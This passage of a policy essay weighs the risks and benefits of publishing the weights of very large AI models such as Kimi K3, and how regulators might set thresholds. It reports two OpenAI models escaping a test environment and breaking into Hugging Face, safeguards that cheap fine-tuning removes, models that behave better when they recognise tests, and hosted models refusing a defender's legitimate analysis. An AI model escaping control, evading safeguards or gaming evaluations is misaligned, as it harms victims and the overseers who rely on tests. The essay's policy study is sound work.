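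But Ament and colleagues paid companies, including Z.ai, to run GLM-5.3 for them, without triggering any company's safeguards. An attacker could have done the same if Z.ai had kept the weights and offered the model with equally weak safeguards. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that offering the model without effective safeguards is dangerous than that publishing its weights is. Publication makes the problem harder to correct, because Z.ai can no longer solve it by improving its own service.

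### Safeguards meant to survive publication

The second premise would be false if developers could build safeguards that still worked after the weights were published. One approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. An attacker would then have to teach the model that material, because making it more willing to answer wouldn't be enough.

OpenAI lightly filtered the training data for gpt-oss, removing some hazardous material and cutting several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had learned from the uncut datasets. After both had received the same training to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so halving the data had made no substantial difference. The researchers thought this might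 also mean that an attacker would gain little from adding the missing biology data back.

More thorough filtering appears to work better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept their other abilities and resisted considerable further training on the missing subject. However, they could still use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool. Web browsing was also an important part of the improvement in biology in OpenAI's study.

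Nobody appears to have shown publicly that such filtering works for a model as large as Kimi K3. Larger models retain more rare facts, so a few documents that slip through a filter might affect them more.

Amodei also mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training, which generally tries to confine a type of knowledge to one part of a network. A developer could then leave that part out of the published version and keep it for approved users. Amodei calls the research promising but does not say how well the method works against someone who retrains the published part.

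Both approaches suit biology better than computer security. A developer can remove documents about dangerous viruses and still have a useful model. But finding flaws in software takes much the same skills as repairing it, so removing the ability to attack would probably make the model a worse programmer. Özcan and colleagues mention other proposals, such as making a trained model forget selected knowledge or designing it to resist tampering. Critics have found that these methods either damage useful abilities or fail against deliberate attempts to get around them, but Özcan and colleagues think it is too early to dismiss the methods.

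### Whether size keeps attackers out

Someone might accept the case for withholding a small dangerous model but still favor publishing a very large one, on the grounds that attackers have to run a model to misuse it and don't have the scarce hardware needed to run one that large.

For now, Kimi K3's size makes it harder to run, but the smaller GLM-5.3 appears to be more capable in computer security. GLM-5.3 has 700 billion parameters, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), a quarter as many as Kimi K3. On ExploitBench, which tests turning flaws into working attacks, jyn gives GLM-5.3's score as 54.4%, while UK AISI and CAISI measured 32% for Kimi K3. Different testers produced these scores, so the gap is only approximate. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in computer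 security in September. At 4 bits per parameter, GLM-5.3 takes up a little less than 400 gigabytes, which fits on one eight-chip server or one of Apple's largest Mac Studios.

Attackers could rent the hardware to run even Kimi K3. The weights fit on 24 H100 chips, which would cost about $2,400 a day at Interconnects' estimate of $10,000 a day for 100 chips. Two H200 servers, at the $3 per chip-hour used earlier, would cost about $1,150 a day. The real price depends on the provider and the length of the contract. At these rates, the imaginary attacker in OpenAI's study could run Kimi K3 for more than a year on a million dollars.

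The attacker could reduce the cost per task by running many copies of an attack at once. If about 18 hacking agents shared the two H200 servers, the cost per token would fall to the price Moonshot charges. An automated attack can therefore use private machines much more efficiently than a person typing questions.

Using a hosting company is cheaper still for anyone who needs only one agent. At 50 tokens a second, an agent writing nonstop produces 4.3 million tokens a day, which cost about $65 at Moonshot's output price. Ament and colleagues' experiment shows that this can be enough for a serious attack if the host doesn't check what its customers are doing. Attackers who want privacy have to pay for their own machines, but for GLM-5.3 that might not cost much more. Renting one eight-chip H200 server for the full 48 hours would cost about $1,150, close to the cost of each Firefox attack, though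 a single server might work more slowly than the hosts did.

Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organization, infrastructure, money and available time. A model's size matters mainly for infrastructure and money, so it excludes some attackers and hardly affects others:

| Attacker | Can they run Kimi K3? | What published weights add |
|---|---|---|
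| A person with a gaming computer | Only through a host | A choice of hosts, some of which may have weak checks |
| A criminal group with tens of thousands of dollars | Yes, on rented machines | A capable model that nobody monitors |
| A government without a leading AI developer | Yes, on its own machines | A model it can retrain for its own purposes |
| A government with a leading AI developer | Yes, easily | Little, if its own models are as good |

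Published weights make the most difference to the two groups in the middle, which can pay to run a large model but couldn't train one. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminal hackers could use private AI agents throughout an operation, from breaking into a network to extending their control of it, while a few people supervise. A single modest ransom could cover a day's chip rental. By contrast, Amodei worries mainly that authoritarian governments will build powerful models of their own. He thinks it doesn't matter whether those models have open weights, because the most dangerous one might be a secret military model.

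A large model's size also offers no protection when a smaller model has the same abilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, under a license that lets anyone use and modify it. According to jyn, the model runs on hardware that costs $5,000 to $15,000, and in one test it produced about 20 tokens a second on a $6,000 graphics card. When jyn wrote, nobody had measured the smaller model's hacking ability separately, and the guess that it was about as good as GLM-5.3 or slightly worse may overestimate it.

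Publishing Kimi K3 also lets anyone distill it into a smaller model on private machines, where its developer can't detect or block them. If distillation takes about 4 billion tokens of text, the amount Epoch AI considered enough for R1, generating that text would cost about $60,000 at Moonshot's price. One well-funded group could pay that and give the smaller model to everyone else.

### What size still does

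Size raises the cost of private misuse. A few thousand dollars a day is too much for many people who might otherwise experiment with an attack. Tse and colleagues are therefore right that better-funded actors pose most of the risk from the largest models, as long as hosts turn the others away.

Because most users of such a model depend on somebody else's chips, hosts and rental companies can also restrict its use. A company that rents out whole servers knows who pays and how many chips they use but, unlike a host, usually can't see what the model writes. Both can lose customers to competitors in countries with looser rules.

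Hosts would also have trouble telling attackers from defenders. Ament and colleagues described their task as a security exercise, and real security staff make similar requests. A host that blocked all such requests would also deprive defenders of the model. Checking who customers are may therefore work better than judging each request, though it would take time and exclude some legitimate researchers.

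These controls become much less effective once a model that fits on home hardware can do the same work. Epoch AI measured the delay before that happens at 6 to 12 months for general abilities. A delay of that length can help with securing software. Fasano and colleagues report that Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software while Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, although each flaw still needs a repair that reaches users. Firefox and Chrome have moved to weekly updates, which leave attackers less time to exploit the flaws that published repairs reveal.

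A more pessimistic article in Lawfare argues that governments can't keep dangerous models away from attackers and should prepare for everyone to have one as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. It recommends putting less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing government and private systems. This makes sense for software, which companies can repair quickly if they have the staff and money. But repairs still take time, so delaying attackers' access to these models may still be useful.

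A delay of several months would help less in biology, where Amodei expects defenses to take years. Hardware costs would also be less of an obstacle. Someone attacking a computer network may need agents that work for days, while someone seeking help with a pathogen might need only a few very good answers, as Ord pointed out, and these could cost far less.

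## The case for publishing weights, and whether size weakens it

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter on Microsoft's website dated 24 July 2026, opposes a prohibition on open weights, though it concedes that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. The signatories expect open weights to widen access to AI, increase competition, give customers more control, help defenders against cyberattacks and let outsiders examine the models. Some of these benefits go only to people who can run the model, and few people can run Kimi K3.

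### Who signed the letter

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the US government might ban the most advanced Chinese models. American companies had come to depend on such models. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* cites an estimate that Chinese open-weight models' share of business use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the summer of 2026. Within days, a trade association of small start-ups wrote a letter objecting to a ban, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then posted it.

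The first 25 signatories to the open-weights letter were chipmakers, server vendors, cloud operators, software and security firms, and venture funds. James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, pointed out that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI, which sell closed models, joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, and the list has since grown to about 270 names. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* describes Anthropic as the only frontier lab that declined. State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) noted that Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, signed.

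Many signatories stand to gain from open weights. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies train and run models, and Artzi adds that Nvidia benefits if none of them grows strong enough to design its own chips. Hosting companies earn money from models that somebody else paid to train. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists ten companies besides Moonshot that serve Kimi K3, and nine of them signed.

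Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all lose sales to cheap open models, so commercial interest alone can't explain why only Anthropic refused to sign the letter. Signing may have been easy for the other two, since the letter doesn't commit anyone to publish anything. Artzi suspects that some companies signed on the advice of their public relations departments.

The two sides agree on more than the list of names suggests. Amodei, replying for Anthropic, agreed that open weights expand access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

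### Access and competition among hosts

The signatories say that start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on open models without training their own or paying for a frontier model for every task. They also recommend using the largest models for the hardest problems and small, specialized ones for everything else. For most everyday work, then, their argument for access is about models much smaller than Kimi K3.

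Some benefits of access to weights disappear at Kimi K3's size. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives the example of a rescue drone, which has to run its model on board because even a few tens of milliseconds of delay from a distant data center is too long. Kimi K3 would need a rack of equipment too heavy for a drone to carry.

People who only want Kimi K3's answers can get them from a host, since companies host the model despite its size. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven hosts on OpenRouter when Moonshot published the weights, most of them charging the same as Moonshot. OpenRouter's *MoonshotAI* page for Kimi K3 later listed 19. The table compares Kimi K3 with two smaller open-weight models, using OpenRouter's *MoonshotAI* page for Kimi K2.6 and its *DeepSeek* page for the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The parameter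 counts for these two come from LLM Reference's *Kimi K2.6 on OpenRouter* and *DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenRouter*.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Hosts | Output price per million tokens | Median offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 12 | $1.80 to $5.25 | $3.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 17 | $1.74 to $5.94 | $3.96 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 19 | $9.50 to $22.50 | $15.00 |

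The largest model has the most hosts, probably because it is the most in demand. Input prices vary even more than output prices. Before any discount for repeated input, a task that reads 100,000 tokens and writes 10,000 with Kimi K3 costs 12 cents at the cheapest offer, 45 cents at Moonshot's own price, and 68 cents at the most expensive offer. The cheapest offer for this task also handled the largest share of Kimi K3's traffic on OpenRouter, 14.4%, so at least some customers compare prices.

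The hosts' services differ somewhat. Artificial Analysis tested eleven, including Moonshot's, and found their accuracy ranged from 95% to 101% of a reference installation's. Some of that range may be measurement error. Databricks accepted only 205,000 tokens of text at a time, while the others accepted a million.

Moonshot's license limits competition. The license for Kimi K2 only required very large services to display the model's name. Under the new license, a company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million a year, counting its affiliates, must first reach an agreement with Moonshot. The blog Interconnected says this threshold is so low that almost every host exceeds it, although companies that run the model for their own use should still pay nothing. A Reuters report carried by Euronext said Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their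 revenue from Kimi K3.

A host that gives up 30% of its revenue must charge 43% more to keep the same income. At the median prices in the table, customers pay about a third more per active parameter for Kimi K3 than for Kimi K2.6, and nearly 80% more than for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The fee could account for much of the difference, but so could strong demand or the need for larger servers. Several hosts undercut Moonshot, one of them by 37%. Nearly half of the offers for Kimi K3 match Moonshot's output price exactly, but this isn't clear evidence of weak competition, since a third of the offers for DeepSeek V4 Pro also share one price.

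The license is stricter partly because of the model's size, since a company that spends heavily on training has more reason to want a share of the revenue. RedMonk describes a similar pattern at Alibaba, which published a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under a standard open-source license but restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version.

### Control without owning the machines

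An organization that runs a model on its own servers doesn't have to show its data to anyone. One that uses a hosting company has to trust that company, but can choose which one. An American law firm that doesn't want to send documents to a Chinese company may be satisfied with an American host. A European customer that wants its requests kept inside Europe has fewer options. OpenRouter offers one such host for Kimi K2.6 but none for Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, so to use either of those, the customer would have to make a separate arrangement or rent servers.

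The signatories also promise that organizations can adapt open models and own the improvements, but customers who rent access may have to accept extra conditions. Databricks' terms prohibit customers from using Kimi models or their output to build a product that competes with the models, which Databricks describes as proprietary. A company that wants to train its own specialized model on Kimi K3's answers would need to check whether that counts as competing.

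Size does less to weaken the argument that open weights protect users from losing access. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models were unavailable for nearly three weeks after the government's order in June, and customers had nowhere else to get them. Moonshot can't cause a similar outage for Kimi K3 by shutting down its own service, because other companies have the weights.

But the hosts will serve an old model only as long as enough people pay for it. Moonshot has already introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Artificial Analysis now marks Kimi K3 as deprecated and tests it less often. If the hosts drop a small model, people with a saved copy can still run it on their own computers, but people with a saved copy of Kimi K3 would have to rent or buy servers to use it.

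Governments can also restrict a large model more easily because its users depend on hosts. Interconnected points out that agreements between Moonshot and American hosts are business transactions, which officials can probably prohibit more easily than a download. An order to a few dozen hosts would cut off most American users of Kimi K3, but it would barely affect users of a model that runs on a gaming card.

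### Who does the scrutinizing

The letter compares open models to open-source software, which many programmers inspect and improve. Brookings likewise says anyone can scrutinize open systems, while only the developer's employees can examine the inner workings of closed models. Scrutinizing Kimi K3, however, requires at least two H200 servers or the money to rent them.

Most academics can't afford the hardware to study very large models, but publishing the weights still helps because everyone can use what a few well-equipped groups find. If a university with the necessary hardware discovered that Kimi K3 wrote insecure code under certain conditions, every customer of every host could take precautions. However, fewer people with less varied backgrounds can look for problems, and the groups that can afford the hardware may share interests and overlook the same ones.

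The comparison with open-source software has a weakness, whatever the model's size. A programmer who finds a mistake in code can usually point to the faulty line and propose a replacement, but someone who finds a dangerous behavior in a model may not know which weights cause it, and the remedy is often more training. This is one reason to doubt that access to weights automatically leads to better safeguards.

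One advantage of large size is that corrections are easier to distribute. If Moonshot or an outside group produced a corrected version of Kimi K3, it would reach most users as soon as about twenty hosts installed it. With a small model, thousands of people would each have to replace their own copy. Attackers with private servers would keep the old version in either case.

### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

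The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and respond to attacks. On 27 July Nvidia and more than 25 other companies founded the Open Secure AI Alliance, which wants regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

Both sides pointed to an incident earlier that month, in which two OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first asked commercial models to help analyze the attack, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. Hugging Face then analyzed the attack with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept sensitive records inside the company. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about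 US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) concluded that a ban on Chinese models would have deprived an American company of the tool it used to defend itself.

People more cautious about open weights concluded instead that powerful models can escape their developers' control and that somebody has to be able to stop them. Artzi notes that when a closed model breaks into a system, the victim has a company to hold responsible, as Hugging Face did. With a downloaded model, the victim may never find out who was running it.

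The incident is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that won't refuse them, but weaker evidence that the weights have to be public. A developer could give approved security teams a closed version with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic does with Mythos. But a company under attack can't wait for approval, so this works only for organizations that applied beforehand. Hugging Face recommends that defenders have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, but adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models.

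Hugging Face also had servers available, but many defenders don't. One reader asked in the comments whether an organization with few chips could defend itself this way, and another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four of Nvidia's small desktop machines. Kimi K3 would not run on those machines, so a hospital that wanted to use it would have to send records of the attack to a host, whose filters might block them as the closed models did. A smaller open model is therefore more useful than a larger one for defenders with limited resources, especially since GLM-5.3 does better than Kimi K3 on at least some security tests.

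Equal access to a model doesn't necessarily give defenders an advantage. In software, both sides can search for flaws in the same way, and the outcome depends on who acts first. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to find the flaws, fix them and deliver the fixes to every user. The attacks on Firefox described earlier succeeded after the flaws were fixed but before users had the fixes. Publishing a model lets both sides start at the same time, which suits a company that can update its products within days but not one with old equipment that nobody maintains.

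In the long run, defenders may have the advantage in software, because each repair is permanent and a program has a limited number of serious flaws. But programmers keep adding new code, so the advantage depends on whether they check it with equally good models before releasing it.

Biology has no comparably quick repair process, which is why Amodei fears that attackers would have a large advantage there. RedMonk thinks such worries may be somewhat overstated because making a biological weapon is hard in practice. That difficulty would make attacks rarer, but it wouldn't speed up defense. The letter discusses the balance between attackers and defenders only in cybersecurity, and gives no reason to expect the same balance in other fields.

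### Concentrated power

The case for open weights goes beyond customers' interests. If only a few companies can train the largest models and all of them keep the weights, outsiders won't be able to check those companies' abilities and will depend on their decisions about access and price. The signatories warn that a few closed models would become single points of failure. Brookings fears that such companies would also shape regulation to keep competitors out. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition, although OpenAI signed the letter about a week later.

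The July incident supports the worry about unchecked abilities. One of the two OpenAI models involved was unreleased, and outsiders learned something about its abilities because it had broken into Hugging Face. When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it still didn't know which model had attacked it, and OpenAI didn't announce until the following week that its own models were responsible.

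But the right to publish weights would not have prevented this, because it does not oblige developers to publish, and OpenAI had no wish to publish that model. Open models can reduce a leading company's power indirectly, by giving its customers an alternative that is only some months behind. Outsiders would still need access to the company's most capable private model to find out what it can do, but a government could require outside testing without requiring publication. Fortune (2026) reported that in August Amodei rejected as false the choice between regulation that concentrates power and wide distribution through open models.

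Publishing the weights also gives the model to rival states, and its size does little to stop them from using it, because a government can afford hardware that most individuals can't. Chinese officials appear to have the same concern about their own country's models. Lawfare reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models.

Amodei worries more than most people about authoritarian governments, but he doesn't use the danger of arming them as an argument against open weights. He would rather limit their supply of chips, which they need to train new models and to run existing ones for millions of people.

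The shortage of chips also limits how far publication can spread power within a country. Free weights end the developer's exclusive control of a model, but anyone running it still needs a data center. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own many of the largest ones, and all three signed the letter. A market with 19 hosts is much less concentrated than one with a single seller, and smaller companies such as Fireworks and Together can compete in it. Training remains concentrated however many hosts there are. The signatories ask the government to expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers, in effect admitting that weights alone are not enough.

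Someone also has to keep paying for new models. Artzi notes that open-source software depends mainly on donated labor, while training a model requires expensive chips and electricity that volunteers can't donate. RedMonk quotes Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, as saying of such models in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." The companies that give their models away usually want to sell something else, such as chips, cloud services or consulting, and Chinese developers also benefit from state investment. As models grow, fewer sponsors can afford this. If the remaining sponsors lose interest in funding new releases, the published weights will remain available but will gradually fall behind the private models they were supposed to keep in check.

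## What should trigger a restriction: parameters, training compute, capability or origin

In July 2024 NTIA, the American telecommunications agency, advised the US government not to restrict open weights for the time being. It found too little evidence of added harm to justify restrictions, and recommended that the government monitor new models and be ready to act. But a government that follows this advice still has to decide which models should worry it. Lawmakers and officials have proposed or used four triggers:

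| Trigger | What it measures | Checking and evasion | Link to danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The size of the stored model | Easy to check only if the weights are public; a developer can train a smaller model for longer | Weak |
| Training compute | The resources spent on training | Regulators depend on the developer's records; distillation and sparse designs lower the count | Moderate, and weaker as training improves |
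| Capability | What the model can do in tests | Needs expert testers with access; others can modify the model afterward | Strong for the abilities tested |
| Origin | Who trained the model | Easy to check for the original, hard for renamed copies | Weak for misuse, stronger for hidden faults and dependence |

### Counting parameters

American policy once used parameter count as part of its definition of a risky model. President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110, which commissioned the NTIA report, defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one with at least tens of billions of parameters that also met several other conditions. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

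Sparsity makes parameter counts ambiguous. Kimi K3 has more total parameters than the dense Llama 3.1 405B but fewer active ones, so which model counts as larger depends on the number a rule uses. For closed models, a regulator would also need the developer to disclose that number.

A rule covering every model with at least a trillion total parameters would include Kimi K2.5 but not the smaller GLM-5.3, which is better at hacking. Small models also keep improving. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, a model of about a trillion parameters from September 2025, scores 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Qwen 3.5 Flash, which came out five months later, has the same score with 35 billion parameters. A developer could also stay under the limit fairly cheaply by training a smaller model on more data.

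*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) still treats size as a rough proxy for capability, and notes that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text generators were about 400 times larger than others. A difference that large usually matters, so a parameter count could help a regulator exempt very small models. It is much less useful for deciding which of the rest to restrict, and a rule aimed at the largest models would first restrict those that attackers find hardest to run privately.

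### Training compute in European and Californian law

The European Union's AI Act uses training compute as its trigger. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm in the EU, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The total includes pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and can argue that its model is an exception. If the Commission disagrees, the developer must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

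Below the threshold, the Act exempts developers of open-source models from preparing the technical documentation that other developers must give to regulators and to companies building on their models. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, so a developer whose open-source model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP must meet the documentation requirements as well as the additional duties for systemic risk.

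A model with published weights qualifies for the exemption only if its license lets anyone use, modify and share it freely. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission took the view that a license fails this test if it restricts use above a certain number of users or requires separate licenses for some commercial uses. Moonshot's license for Kimi K3, which requires larger hosting companies to negotiate an agreement, would probably fail regardless of the model's training compute.

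These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order changes, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. Such an order could stop official downloads of an open-weight model and affect hosting companies, but it would not remove the copies people already have. This is probably why the EU's voluntary code of practice, as Özcan and colleagues describe it, encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards and documentation before release.

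California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting compute used for later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law doesn't exempt open-weight models or ban their release. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws on safety plans and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

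Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so by the formula given earlier it would cross the European threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens. Kimi K2 trained on nearly that many, so Kimi K3 is probably above the threshold. It would have needed 160 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold in pretraining, which is most of the unique data that Nesov thinks any developer could collect. Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model, is therefore probably outside California's definition of a frontier model.

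### A weaker model above the line

Epoch AI's data show how poorly a fixed amount of compute can separate strong models from weak ones:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability index | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | Yes | No |
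| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | No | No |

Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with just over a quarter of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-4. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points higher, a difference almost three times as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Of the two, the European presumption of systemic risk covers only GPT-4, the weaker model. xAI may have used 86 times as much compute as Moonshot to train Grok 4, which scores about the same as Kimi K2.5. But Epoch AI rates its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, and those for Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4 as likely.

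Sparser networks and better training methods probably explain much of the difference. Distillation is especially hard to cover with a compute rule. The threshold counts the compute a developer uses for its own model, including to generate training text, but apparently not the compute another company used to train the teacher model.

The example shows that the presumption can miss models with much greater general ability than some it covers. It doesn't prove that Kimi K2.5 is more dangerous than GPT-4, because the index measures general ability. The Commission can partly remedy such omissions by designating a model below the line as a systemic risk after considering its capabilities, parameters, number of users and other criteria.

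Lowering the threshold would help less than it seems. At 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it would cover Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, but also gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released after tests suggested that it added little to the risk from existing models. The threshold would have to keep changing as training methods improved, and more companies would cross it each year simply because they could afford more chips.

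A compute rule also deals poorly with changes people make to a model after its release. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of removing the safeguards from Z.ai's latest model at a few thousand dollars of computing. At the chip prices assumed earlier, that buys roughly 10²¹ FLOP, about a ten-thousandth of the European threshold.

Still, developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training begins, so regulators can ask them to prepare in advance, which they cannot do with a test of the finished model. The figure is harder to check, because outsiders can estimate it only if they know enough about the model or the chips. Epoch AI has no estimate for most models released in 2026. Regulators can therefore reasonably use compute to decide which developers must report to them, but it is a poor way to decide which weights developers may publish.

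### Testing what a model can do

A capability rule would apply to models based on how well they perform dangerous tasks. The mandatory tests Amodei proposed in his July statement for Anthropic would work this way and cover cyber, biological and alignment risks. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules based on capability, with independent assessment and evaluations before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026).

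Some of these three risks are easier to test than others. Testers can measure hacking ability fairly directly, but they have to judge biological risk from harmless substitutes. For alignment, testers look for signs that a model deceives people, evades controls or pursues aims its developer did not intend. A good result is hard to interpret because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual.

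Someone also has to run the tests. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three bills in Congress. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they divide the work differently:

| Bill | Who would test | Conditions for release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The model must meet government safety standards |
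| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | The developer needs approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | No binding federal standards, though the government could block a model |

Government evaluators can use classified information about weapons and attackers and don't depend on AI companies for business, but they would need rare skills and a lot of hardware. Independent organizations could grow faster, but they may hesitate to report unfavorable results if developers choose and pay them. SAFE would also cover models that a company uses only internally. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, by which time open-weight models might have caught up with today's best closed ones.

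Sacks, the White House adviser, objects that any such agency would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers. He argues that models would wait in long queues for approval and that China would not accept the same constraints (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Kahn replies that restaurants and carmakers remain competitive under safety rules, and that some Chinese rules, such as those on labeling AI-generated content, are already stricter than American ones. But a delay of a few months hurts an AI developer more than a carmaker, because competitors may have overtaken its model by then. Exempting weaker models would shorten the queue. Amodei says that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets.

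The exemption creates a practical problem, because a regulator can't know which models are capable enough to need testing until somebody has tested them. It could use training compute and ordinary benchmark scores as a first filter, and keep the expensive tests for models that exceed either threshold. Kimi K2.5 would fall below the European compute threshold, but its benchmark scores would be high enough to require the tests.

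### Testing what others may change

A developer that keeps its weights private can limit what customers do with the model, so testers can examine the version customers will use, with its safeguards in place. For an open-weight model, testers have to consider every version that people might make from it. Because removing safeguards is inexpensive, refusals are almost worthless as evidence that an open-weight model is safe. Testers should first train the model to stop refusing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and then measure what it can do.

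The result of a capability test depends on the attacker that testers imagine. If they assume an attacker with a million dollars of computing, a government with a hundred million might get more capability out of the model. A new tool or training method can also add abilities to weights that a regulator approved a year earlier. Fully retraining a model as large as Kimi K3 takes several racks of servers, so public laboratories would need racks of their own to test the largest open-weight models properly.

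People can also make a model less safe by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which harmless-looking fine-tuning weakened a model's safeguards and standard evaluations often failed to detect the change. Testing every modified version would be impractical when thousands of them appear. A regulator could instead require new tests from anyone who adds a large amount of training, but the rule would not cover changes that need little training.

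Open weights make it easier to catch a developer that submits a weaker version of a model for testing and releases a stronger one. Anyone can compare the digital fingerprints of the tested and published files. With a closed model, a regulator needs continuing access to the company's servers to confirm that the model in use is the one that was tested.

Foreign developers are the largest gap. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global, and include China, to be effective. He thinks an agreement may be possible on biological weapons, since a pandemic would threaten China too. Without one, an American law could require tests before Moonshot or its hosts offered a model in the United States, but Moonshot could still publish the weights from China.

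### Current policy in the United States

Federal policy uses a capability threshold, but only to identify models for voluntary government access. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which directs officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they share such a model with other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory license for developing or publishing a model.

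Keeping the test secret prevents developers from training their models to do well, or badly, on it. But outsiders then can't judge whether the threshold makes sense, and the test covers only cyber capabilities. The system suits a company that plans to give a few partners access first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Chinese developers have little reason to give the NSA their models early, so American officials will usually have to examine those models after release.

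In September six companies signed a separate accord with the White House, which set deadlines for it in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the signatories as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by the end of January. The promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

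No general federal rule therefore stops an American company from publishing weights, whatever the model's size or abilities. In practice the government has more influence than the order suggests, as the shutdown of Fable 5 in June showed. Hashim and colleagues write that a licensing law would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. Congress may change the rules, but its members disagree about how. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state laws. The three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would leave stronger state laws in place.

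### Restricting models by country

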